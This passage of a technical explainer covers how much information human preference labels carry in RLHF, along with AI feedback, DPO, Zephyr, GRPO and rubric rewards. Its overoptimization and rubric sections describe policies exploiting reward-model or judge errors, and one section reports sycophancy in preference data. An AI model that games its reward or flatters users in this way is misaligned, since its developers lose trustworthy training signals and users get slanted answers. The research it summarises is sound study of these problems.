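Nine responses can be put in 362,880 different orders, so a full ranking contains at most $\log_2 362{,}880 \approx 18.5$ bits. The ranking yields 36 pairs, but those pairs contain about half as much information as 36 separate error-free choices. Ranking still uses reading time well, since it provides up to about 2 bits per response read, compared with half a bit when the annotator picks between two responses.

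According to Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, InstructGPT's training did not use all the information in its rankings. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, but a trainer can instead model the whole ranking as a series of choices: the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. Zhu and colleagues proved that both approaches converge on the right reward under their assumptions, but that modelling the whole ranking gives more precise estimates when there are many rankings.

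A written demonstration contains far more information than a comparison. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the information in training text at about 3 bits per token. On that assumption, InstructGPT's short demonstrations contained about 114 bits each for contractors' prompts and 264 for customers' prompts, roughly 300 to 700 times the 0.36 bits in a comparison.

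The ratio exaggerates the advantage of demonstrations. Many of the bits in a demonstration only reflect which of several equally good wordings the writer happened to use, while the fraction of a bit in a comparison is entirely about which response is better. Writing a response also usually takes longer than choosing between two.

### One choice between two long responses

A choice between two responses of a few hundred tokens does not show which sentence decided it. Suppose two responses differ in ten ways, such as length, tone and a factual error, and annotators care about only one of them. Finding out which one takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information. Even with perfectly chosen comparisons, that requires at least four labels if annotators make no mistakes, or at least ten if each label provides only 0.36 bits. An annotator who could explain the choice in words might identify the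 difference immediately.

A model trained on too few labels can link human preferences to the wrong feature of a response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Its experiments covered methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model.

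In reinforcement learning, all the tokens in a response share one score, which doesn't show which tokens made the response better or worse. Training therefore needs more sampled responses, rather than more human labels. Zhang (2025) points out in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* that scoring unfinished responses is unreliable because the reward model has learned from complete ones.

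Zhang proposes dividing the final score among tokens or phrases by their Shapley values, a method from game theory. A phrase's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over all the orders in which the phrases could be put together. Suppose phrase A alone would score 0.6, phrase B alone 0.2, and both together 1. A adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.7, and B's is 0.3. The credits add up to the original score. Assigning credit more accurately can reduce the number of samples that reinforcement learning needs, but it adds no information about what people prefer.

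Developers can also make each label more specific by changing which responses annotators compare. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a model generate a tree of responses that share an opening and then branch at different points. If two responses have the same first half, an annotator's choice between them must depend on the second half. In theory, this reduces the reward model's uncertainty by up to a factor on the order of $\log n / \log\log n$ for $n$ comparisons. This expression equals 4.7 for 100,000 comparisons, but the theory doesn't specify the constant that multiplies it. On three language tasks, the method won an average of 65% of comparisons with the baselines.

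### Pairs that are too similar or too different

If two responses share too much, however, the choice between them provides little information. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which shows how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. Liu, Shi and Sun give the formula for a reward model that scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. With only one feature, the information that a label provides about its weight is

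$$I = \sigma(g)\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\,(\Delta\phi)^2$$

where $g$ is the gap between the two scores and $\Delta\phi$ is the difference in the feature. If the true weight is 1, $g$ and $\Delta\phi$ are equal, which gives the following values.

| Gap in score | How often people choose the better response | Fisher information from one label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
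| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

A label is most informative when the gap is about 2.4. With a gap of 0.1, annotators are almost guessing, and about 176 labels provide as much information as one label at 2.4. With a gap of 10, almost everyone makes the same choice, so the label is almost entirely predictable.

The two responses in a real comparison tend to be too similar to teach the model much, because both usually come from the same model. Ziegler and colleagues partly blamed such pairs for their own disagreements over which response was better, since even people who understood the task in the same way often chose differently. The responses become more alike as the model improves, as Meta found in its later batches. Researchers have since developed ways to select more informative pairs.

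### Disagreement among annotators

The figure of 0.36 bits assumes that annotators want the same thing and differ only by mistake. Some annotators are more careful than others, and the models that Liu, Shi and Sun survey represent this by multiplying the score gap by a reliability $c$ for each annotator:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(c\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)$$

When two responses differ by 1 point, an annotator with $c = 1$ picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and an annotator with $c = 0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. When the responses are close in quality, the Fisher information in a label grows with $c^2$, so one label from the first annotator provides as much information as four from the second.

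Real differences in taste are a separate problem. Suppose half the annotators always prefer the shorter response and the other half the longer one. Each annotator is consistent, but a single reward model learns nothing about the right length, however many of their labels it gets. If the model also received information about who made each choice, each label could provide a full bit of information. Liu, Shi and Sun describe reward models that use such information, but developers must still decide whose preferences the assistant should follow.

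### Labels that go out of date

How quickly labels go out of date depends on how far training moves the policy. Suppose training only narrows the policy to a subset of the starting model's responses, keeping their relative probabilities the same. If the policy has moved 10 nats from the starting model, that subset made up $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, of the starting model's responses. Of 100,000 labelled responses from the starting model, only four or five would be in the subset the policy now writes.

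When few labeled examples resemble a response, the reward model has to estimate its score from less similar ones. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which choosing the response with the highest estimated reward always leaves the policy a fixed distance from the best possible one, even with unlimited labels. This happens because some rare responses get estimated scores that are too high by chance. Their remedy is to lower a response's score when the data contains little evidence about it. They suggest that the penalties already used in RLHF partly serve this purpose.

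The other remedy is the one that Anthropic and Meta used: collecting new labels on the current policy's responses.

### How fast the reward error falls

Statistical theory also gives a rate at which the reward model's errors shrink. Zhu and colleagues assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that the true score of a response is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Let $w$ be the true weights and $\hat{w}$ the weights estimated from $n$ comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

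$$\|\hat{w}-w\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score gaps across the labelled pairs, and $C$ is a constant. Because of the square root, halving the bound takes four times as many labels, and dividing it by ten takes a hundred times as many.

The features come from the underlying language model. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. For 95% confidence, $\log(1/\delta)$ is only about 3, which is tiny compared with the number of features. If $C$ were 1, reaching a typical error of 0.1 points would take about 410,000 labels with LLaMA 7B and 820,000 with LLaMA 70B.

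These are not predictions, because the real value of $C$ is unknown and developers usually train the features along with the weights. The bound covers the worst case, in which every feature matters, but a simple task such as judging sentiment may depend on only a few. It applies only to pairs like the labelled ones, so it guarantees nothing about what the policy will write later.

### Labels and overoptimization

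A small average error in the reward model can still do damage when training searches for responses that the model scores too highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how labels affect this. Buying enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the team used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. It labelled pairs of responses without random mistakes, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

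They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which is another name for rejection sampling with $n$ candidates. Let $s$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The large model's score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(s) = s\,(a - b\,s), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(s) = s\,(a - b\log s)$$

with different fitted values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. The constant $a$ determines how quickly quality rises, and $b$ how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $s = a/2b$ and is back to its starting level at $s = a/b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, for instance, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at 6.25 nats, and the gain is gone at 25 nats. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $s = e^{a/b-1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with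 60,000.

More labels raised the peak score and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many labels helped substantially, but training four times on the same labels made no difference. People would probably have to provide more than 2,000 labels, because human labels contain mistakes. At 0.36 bits per label, it would take about 5,500 to match the information in 2,000 error-free choices.

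A KL penalty did not make the labels more useful either. In these experiments it had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges the outputs.

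### Diminishing returns

Gao and colleagues found smooth trends for the size of the reward model but no equally clean rule for the number of labels. Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their theory, a policy may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point and learns from $M$ comparisons. Measured in standard deviations of the reward, its average gain is at most

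$$\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning starts from the fact that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. In this model, the labels reveal nothing about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of these. The best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. That is a 37% increase for 500 times as many labels.

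Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, so this limit might not apply to them. Aouad and colleagues tested this by training reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They then measured the best result each achieved with best-of-$n$ sampling. For the smallest model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

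This experiment used no human labels and did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so adding labels also meant adding prompts. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and some of the early improvement may have come from having more prompts.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on solutions to up to 11,000 mathematics questions. For the same total amount of data, using more questions with fewer solutions each worked better. This suggests that spreading human labels over many prompts would help, although the labels in this study recorded whether an answer was correct, not which answer people preferred.

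Hou and colleagues also measured how much the policy gained from extra computing. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised the average score on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 53.5 when the policy wrote four responses per prompt, and to 53.6 when it wrote 16. Over more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but most benchmark scores levelled off early. Larger policies also benefited less from the same reward model: the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. The team suspected that errors in the reward model, which more sampling could not fix, were limiting the policies.

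Using more prompts in reinforcement learning can reduce a model's performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method for selecting from newly collected training data. Raising the selected share from 10% to 20% or 50% made the final model noticeably worse, perhaps because good prompts were scarce.

### Whether a few bits are enough

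If the model had little left to learn, a small number of comparisons would be enough, even with little information in each. Pretraining already teaches a model to write in many styles, including that of a helpful assistant. Choosing one of 1,000 equally likely styles takes only about 10 bits, or about 28 comparisons at 0.36 bits each.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known evidence for this view in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no preference labels or reinforcement learning. In 65% of comparisons on 300 test prompts, people judged its responses at least as good as those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Against GPT-4, the figure was 43%. Adding 30 example conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues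 concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

LIMA was trained on few examples, but they contained a lot of information. The responses came to about 685,000 tokens, or roughly 2 million bits at 3 bits per token, while Meta's 1.4 million comparisons contain at most 1.4 million bits. People's judgement also went into selecting the responses. The 400 taken from Stack Exchange websites were each the top answer to a question and had a score of at least 10 from users' votes, so they alone represent at least 4,000 net votes. The model was also less robust than commercial assistants, as its developers acknowledged, and it gave unsafe replies to 6 of the 30 sensitive prompts it was tested on.

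Later studies found that the hypothesis is true of style but not of every skill. According to *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), style and formatting improve little after about 100 examples, but performance on mathematics and multi-step reasoning keeps rising with more examples, following a power law.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the information needed to adapt a model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to get strong results from pretrained models in mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. At 0.36 bits each, about 66,000 comparisons hold three kilobytes of information, and OpenAI collected close to that many for summaries in 2020. Preference labels can therefore hold enough information in principle, but this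 does not show that training on them would find such a program.

The objection is strongest for behaviour that the pretrained model can already produce and people easily recognise, such as a cheerful tone, a consistent format or answering a question instead of continuing it. In the 2019 style tasks, 20,000 labels were no better than 5,000. The objection is much weaker for long reasoning and for choosing between two good responses, where Anthropic's and Meta's reward models were least accurate.

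## 2022 to 2025: replacing the human label

Human comparisons are expensive to collect by the million because each one takes a person two minutes and provides less than half a bit of information. From late 2022, developers found several ways to reduce that expense. AI feedback takes preference labels from a language model instead of a person. Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the labels but trains the language model on them directly. Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the answer. The table shows which cost each method removes.

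| Method | What it removes | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | An annotator's time for each preference label | A capable judging model and written instructions for it |
| DPO | The reward model, the value network and the sampling of responses during training | Preference labels, from people or from a model |
| Verifiable rewards | Preference labels and the reward model | Reinforcement learning, and tasks whose answers a program can check |

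### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's first assistant learned harmlessness from about 44,000 human comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human harmlessness labels with written principles and a model's judgements. The starting model had already learned from human helpfulness labels to follow instructions, including harmful ones.

The first stage produced examples for supervised fine-tuning. Researchers gave the helpful model a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model typically complied, in this case by recommending an app. The researchers then instructed it first to critique its response according to one of the principles, for example by identifying anything harmful, unethical or illegal, and then to rewrite the response accordingly. The revision warned that hacking the wifi would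 invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.

The model went through this cycle four times for each of 182,831 prompts, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful responses. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised almost as well without them.

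The second stage was RLHF with a separate feedback model as the labeller. The fine-tuned model generated two responses to each prompt. The feedback model received them as options A and B, along with one of 16 principles from a second list. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

The label was the pair of probabilities that the feedback model assigned to "A" and "B". If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the reward model's loss is lowest when it scores A higher than B by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, because it then also predicts a 60% preference for A. Unlike a single choice, this soft label records how strong the preference is.

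When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the trained policy gave more extreme responses. The team therefore kept these probabilities between 40% and 60%, so the target gap between two responses' reward scores never exceeded 0.41.

One reward model learned from both the 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of the preference data.

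Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and it almost never gave evasive replies. But the two assistants had learned from different instructions. The human labels came from the earlier project, whose annotators had tended to reward evasion, while the crowdworkers in the new test had instructions to prefer a thoughtful reply. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from better instructions rather than from replacing human labellers with AI. AI feedback also made it easier to change what was rewarded, because Anthropic could edit a few sentences instead of running another round of annotation.

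AI labels did not prevent overoptimization. After too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. According to its announcement, "Claude's new constitution", the document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

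### AI labels compared with human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared human and AI labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They took existing human comparisons of summaries and dialogue and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, label the same pairs. They then trained one small policy on the human labels and another on the AI labels.

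The order of the two responses affected the labels. When the team swapped the order, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the response in the same position in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%. The team therefore used the largest model, asked it about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Human evaluators then judged the trained policies.

| Test | Policy trained on AI labels | Policy trained on human labels |
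|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the supervised model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the supervised model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, the policy trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Correcting for length lowered these figures to 47% and 50%.

The result is surprising because the AI labels had produced less accurate reward models. On summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted 74.2% of held-out human choices, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. But the held-out choices came from the same source as the human training labels, so some of the extra accuracy may have come from learning those annotators' habits, which doesn't necessarily make a summary better.

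Lee and colleagues also report that PaLM 2 matched the human choice on summaries 78% of the time, while people in OpenAI's project had agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. This comparison favors the model because the 78% covers only pairs for which the annotator expressed high confidence.

The team estimated from 2023 list prices that an AI label cost about $0.06 and a human label about $0.67. At those rates, labelling OpenAI's 64,832 summary comparisons would cost about $3,900 with a model and $43,400 with people. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labeller. Adding AI labels to the human ones did not improve the summaries.

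A model can also judge responses throughout training, which is difficult to arrange with people. In one variant, a small PaLM 2 model scored every new response from 1 to 10, and the policy trained on that score without a reward model. This keeps labels from going out of date, but the judge must run on every sampled response. Evaluators preferred this policy's summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same judge.

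In this variant, the judge for helpful dialogue was the same model the policy started from. The trained policy still beat that model 66% of the time, so the model could evidently recognise better responses than it usually wrote.

### UltraFeedback and the judge's biases

Most public datasets of human preferences were small or covered only a few kinds of task. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger preference dataset with GPT-4 as the judge. The team collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a reason for each score. The scores yield about 340,000 comparison pairs.

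Three students judged 400 pairs from four datasets, including this one. GPT-4 agreed with them 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. Agreement is low because the judges could also declare a tie, so random choices would agree only a third of the time.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether human labels added anything. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted 66.8% of choices on average across four human datasets, and adding public human data raised this to 71.0%. But the added data came from the same sources as three of the test sets. On the fourth, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The human labels therefore helped the reward model predict the choices of annotator groups represented in its training data, with little sign of a more general benefit.

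A policy trained on AI labels also learns the judge's biases. Swapping the order of the responses reduces position bias but not a preference for long responses, which is present in both orders. Lee and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may amplify such biases. They consider careful labelling by trained experts the gold standard for fields like medicine and law.

Human labels have biases too. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge responses separately for qualities such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement with the user), and trained a reward model for each quality. Williams then weighted the reward models to best predict the human choices in Anthropic's data, and found that people preferred the more sycophantic responses. With separate reward models, a developer can set the weight for sycophancy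 to zero without collecting new labels.

People remain involved in AI feedback in less visible ways. They write the principles and many of the prompts. GPT-4's judgements also partly reflect earlier human labels, because OpenAI trained it with RLHF. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task to find good instructions for the AI judge, and about 18,000 human ratings to evaluate the policies.

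### Direct preference optimization

Cheaper labels do not simplify the rest of the pipeline. PPO can still require four models in memory, and the policy must keep generating new responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the language model on the labels in one stage.

They started from the formula for the policy $\pi^*$ that earns the most penalised reward, rearranged to give the reward:

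$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

As before, $\rho$ is the frozen starting model. The constant $Z(x)$ involves a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}$$

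The right side contains only probabilities that language models can compute. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and puts this gap into the usual loss for a reward model:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

A response's score is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has made it. Write $g$ for the gap inside the brackets. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

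$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

This makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $1-\sigma(g)$ is large when the policy's implied scores contradict the label and small when they agree with it. When the team left out this weighting, the model could degenerate and produce poor text.

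The model in the earlier example answers "Paris" with probability 0.6 and "Lyon" with probability 0.4. Someone has labelled "Paris" as the better answer, and $\beta$ and the step size are both 1. At first the policy is identical to the starting model, so $g = 0$ and the factor is 0.5. The bracket is $+1$ for the "Paris" logit and $-1$ for the "Lyon" logit, so the first update raises the "Paris" logit by 0.5 and lowers the "Lyon" logit by 0.5.

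| Updates on this label | Probability of "Paris" | Implied gap $g$ | Predicted chance that people prefer "Paris" | Next change in each logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.54 | 82% | 0.18 |

The model generated no answers during this training, and no reward model was used. Further updates on the same label would keep raising the probability of "Paris" by smaller and smaller amounts. A reward model can become overconfident in the same way, but with DPO the overconfidence directly affects the policy's answers.

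DPO needs preference labels, as a reward model does. Rafailov and colleagues used OpenAI's human comparisons of summaries and Anthropic's human comparisons of dialogue. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human evaluators preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. The largest models in these experiments had only 6 billion parameters.

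In those direct comparisons, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries only 47% of the time when it was told just to pick the better summary, because it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When it was also told to judge which summary was more concise, the figure rose to 54%.

### Zephyr

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) combined DPO with AI feedback. The team, at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, first fine-tuned the openly available Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. For DPO, they used the response that GPT-4 had scored highest for each UltraFeedback prompt as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one.

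The project collected no human annotations. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. OpenAI's 2020 summary policy, about the same size, had needed about 7,700 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, although processors had become faster since then.

On MT-Bench, a test of conversations scored from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which used 1.4 million human comparisons, scored 6.86, and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94. On AlpacaEval, a test of single responses, Zephyr scored 90.6% and Llama 2-Chat 92.7%.

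GPT-4 had labelled the training data and also judged both tests, so the scores partly reflect how well Zephyr had learned GPT-4's preferences. Zephyr was much worse than the commercial models at mathematics and coding, and Tunstall and colleagues did not address safety. Even so, it showed that a small group could do preference training with public data and a few hours of computing. UltraFeedback has remained in use, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares its methods with the original pairs.

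### When new responses during training help

Zephyr trained on responses that other models had written in advance. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by training policies offline and online with a loss closely related to DPO's. The offline policy trained on a fixed set of labelled pairs. The online policy wrote new pairs during training, and a preference model trained on the same labelled pairs chose the better response in each.

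Online training gave better results on all four datasets at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best results were also higher. It used no new human labels, but applied the existing ones to the text the policy was currently generating.

Tang and colleagues could not convincingly explain the difference by the variety of the offline data, the quality of its responses, the type of loss or the size of the policy. Offline policies were better at identifying which of two responses people preferred, yet they wrote worse responses. Offline training improved when the labelled responses resembled those of the starting model. A preference model, rather than people, judged all these results.

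In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues varied how often the policy generated new responses. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using a program to check mathematics answers and a reward model to score chat responses. They used GPT-4 to evaluate the chat results.

| Training | Mathematics problems solved (Math500) | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval) |
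|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, all responses written before training | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new responses every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new responses at every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO, new responses at every update | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Renewing the responses even occasionally gave most of the benefit. On mathematics, renewing them only every 100 updates gave 58.9%, as good as any other setting. Infrequent renewal makes training easier to organise, because many machines can write responses in parallel while the policy stays fixed. The results also suggest that ordinary DPO is weaker mostly because its responses are old, since DPO with new ones did about as well as reinforcement learning.

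PPO's advantage over DPO also depends on how accurate the reward is. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) summarises earlier comparisons in which PPO was only about 1% better on average across benchmarks. With a "gold" reward model, which stands in for the true preference, the advantage could reach about 10%. Online training can therefore help most when the reward is almost free of errors, and checking answers provides a reward close to that.

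### DeepSeek-R1 and checked answers

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before its final answer. The company trained it partly on mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. A program compared the model's answer with the known one or ran its code against the tests, and gave a reward if the result was correct. A second automatic check rewarded the required format.

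DeepSeek applied this training directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning, to make an experimental version called R1-Zero. No person judged the reasoning. The model learned to write longer and more careful reasoning because such reasoning led to correct answers more often.

DeepSeek used GRPO, which needs no value network. The policy writes $N$ responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average:

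$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution has an advantage of $+0.75$ and each wrong one has $-0.25$. The table shows other cases.

| Correct solutions out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None are correct | 0 |
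| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | None are wrong |

Rare outcomes receive large advantages, positive for successes and negative for mistakes. DeepSeek's original formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which turns the $\pm 0.5$ in the middle row into $\pm 1$.

If all eight solutions are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, this happened with roughly half the mathematics problems in each batch. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time will produce at least one correct solution in only 7.7% of groups of eight. The method therefore needs a pretrained model that can already solve some of the problems.

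Verifiable rewards still need human work, because someone must write the problems and answers. Lanchantin and colleagues used a dataset of 261,440 problems with answers. But a reference answer, unlike a preference label, can be used to score any number of responses, and it remains correct however much the policy changes.

### What a program can check

Even mathematics is only partly suitable. Lanchantin and colleagues removed problems that asked for a proof, because comparing a final answer with a reference cannot show whether a proof is valid. A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but not one in ordinary prose. They also removed multiple-choice questions. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and each lucky guess would reinforce whatever reasoning came before it. They used a special tool to recognize equivalent answers such as 2/4, 1/2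 and 0.5, because simple text matching would have marked some of them wrong.

Tests check code only for the cases they cover, so a program that passes them can still be wrong. Some writing requests are also only partly checkable. Lambert's example is a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A program can check the first letters but not whether the poem is good.

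Most of the requests for which OpenAI and Anthropic had collected human preferences can't be checked this way. For general requests like these, DeepSeek also used reward models trained on preferences in the last stage of R1's training.

Developers can combine both kinds of reward. Lanchantin and colleagues trained one model on mathematics, where its answers were checked, and on chat, where a reward model scored its responses. It did better on average across the two kinds of task than models trained on only one, and better at chat than a model trained on chat rewards alone.

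### Rubrics

Rubrics extend this approach to tasks without a reference answer. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, and a language model checks each of them. For example, if the prompt asks for a note explaining a blood test to a patient, the rubric might give 3 points for stating the result correctly, 2 for saying when to see a doctor and 1 for avoiding unexplained medical terms. A response that meets the first two criteria earns $5/6 \approx 0.83$, which becomes the reward in reinforcement learning.

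In a later edition of his book, Lambert describes rubric rewards as a recent extension of AI feedback, which began with models choosing between two responses. A rubric lists the features that matter, whereas a reward model learns them from many comparisons. The same rubric can also be used to score any new response to the prompt.

Earlier work supports splitting a judgement into parts. Reward models trained on UltraFeedback's scores for four separate qualities, together with public human data, predicted 71.0% of human choices, compared with 69.9% when GPT-4 gave one overall score. The difference was larger on the one dataset that supplied no training data, at 65.2% against 62.0%. Part of the difference may have another cause, since GPT-4 scored all four responses together on the separate qualities but gave overall scores one response at a time.

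Williams found that a set of small GPT-2 reward models, one for each quality, predicted human choices slightly better than a single Llama 2 reward model with about 20 times as many parameters.

A rubric is less reliable than a checked answer because the model that applies it can make mistakes, which the policy may learn to exploit, and because the rubric can leave out something that matters. If the rubric for the blood test note does not mention tone, the policy is not rewarded for writing kindly. Whoever writes the rubric must therefore anticipate qualities that a person comparing two responses might simply notice.

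### Human preferences in current training

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference labels in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no openly available model comes with all its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent public collections of human preferences for training models. In 2022 and 2023, by contrast, OpenAI published its label counts for InstructGPT, and Anthropic and Meta published theirs for their assistants.

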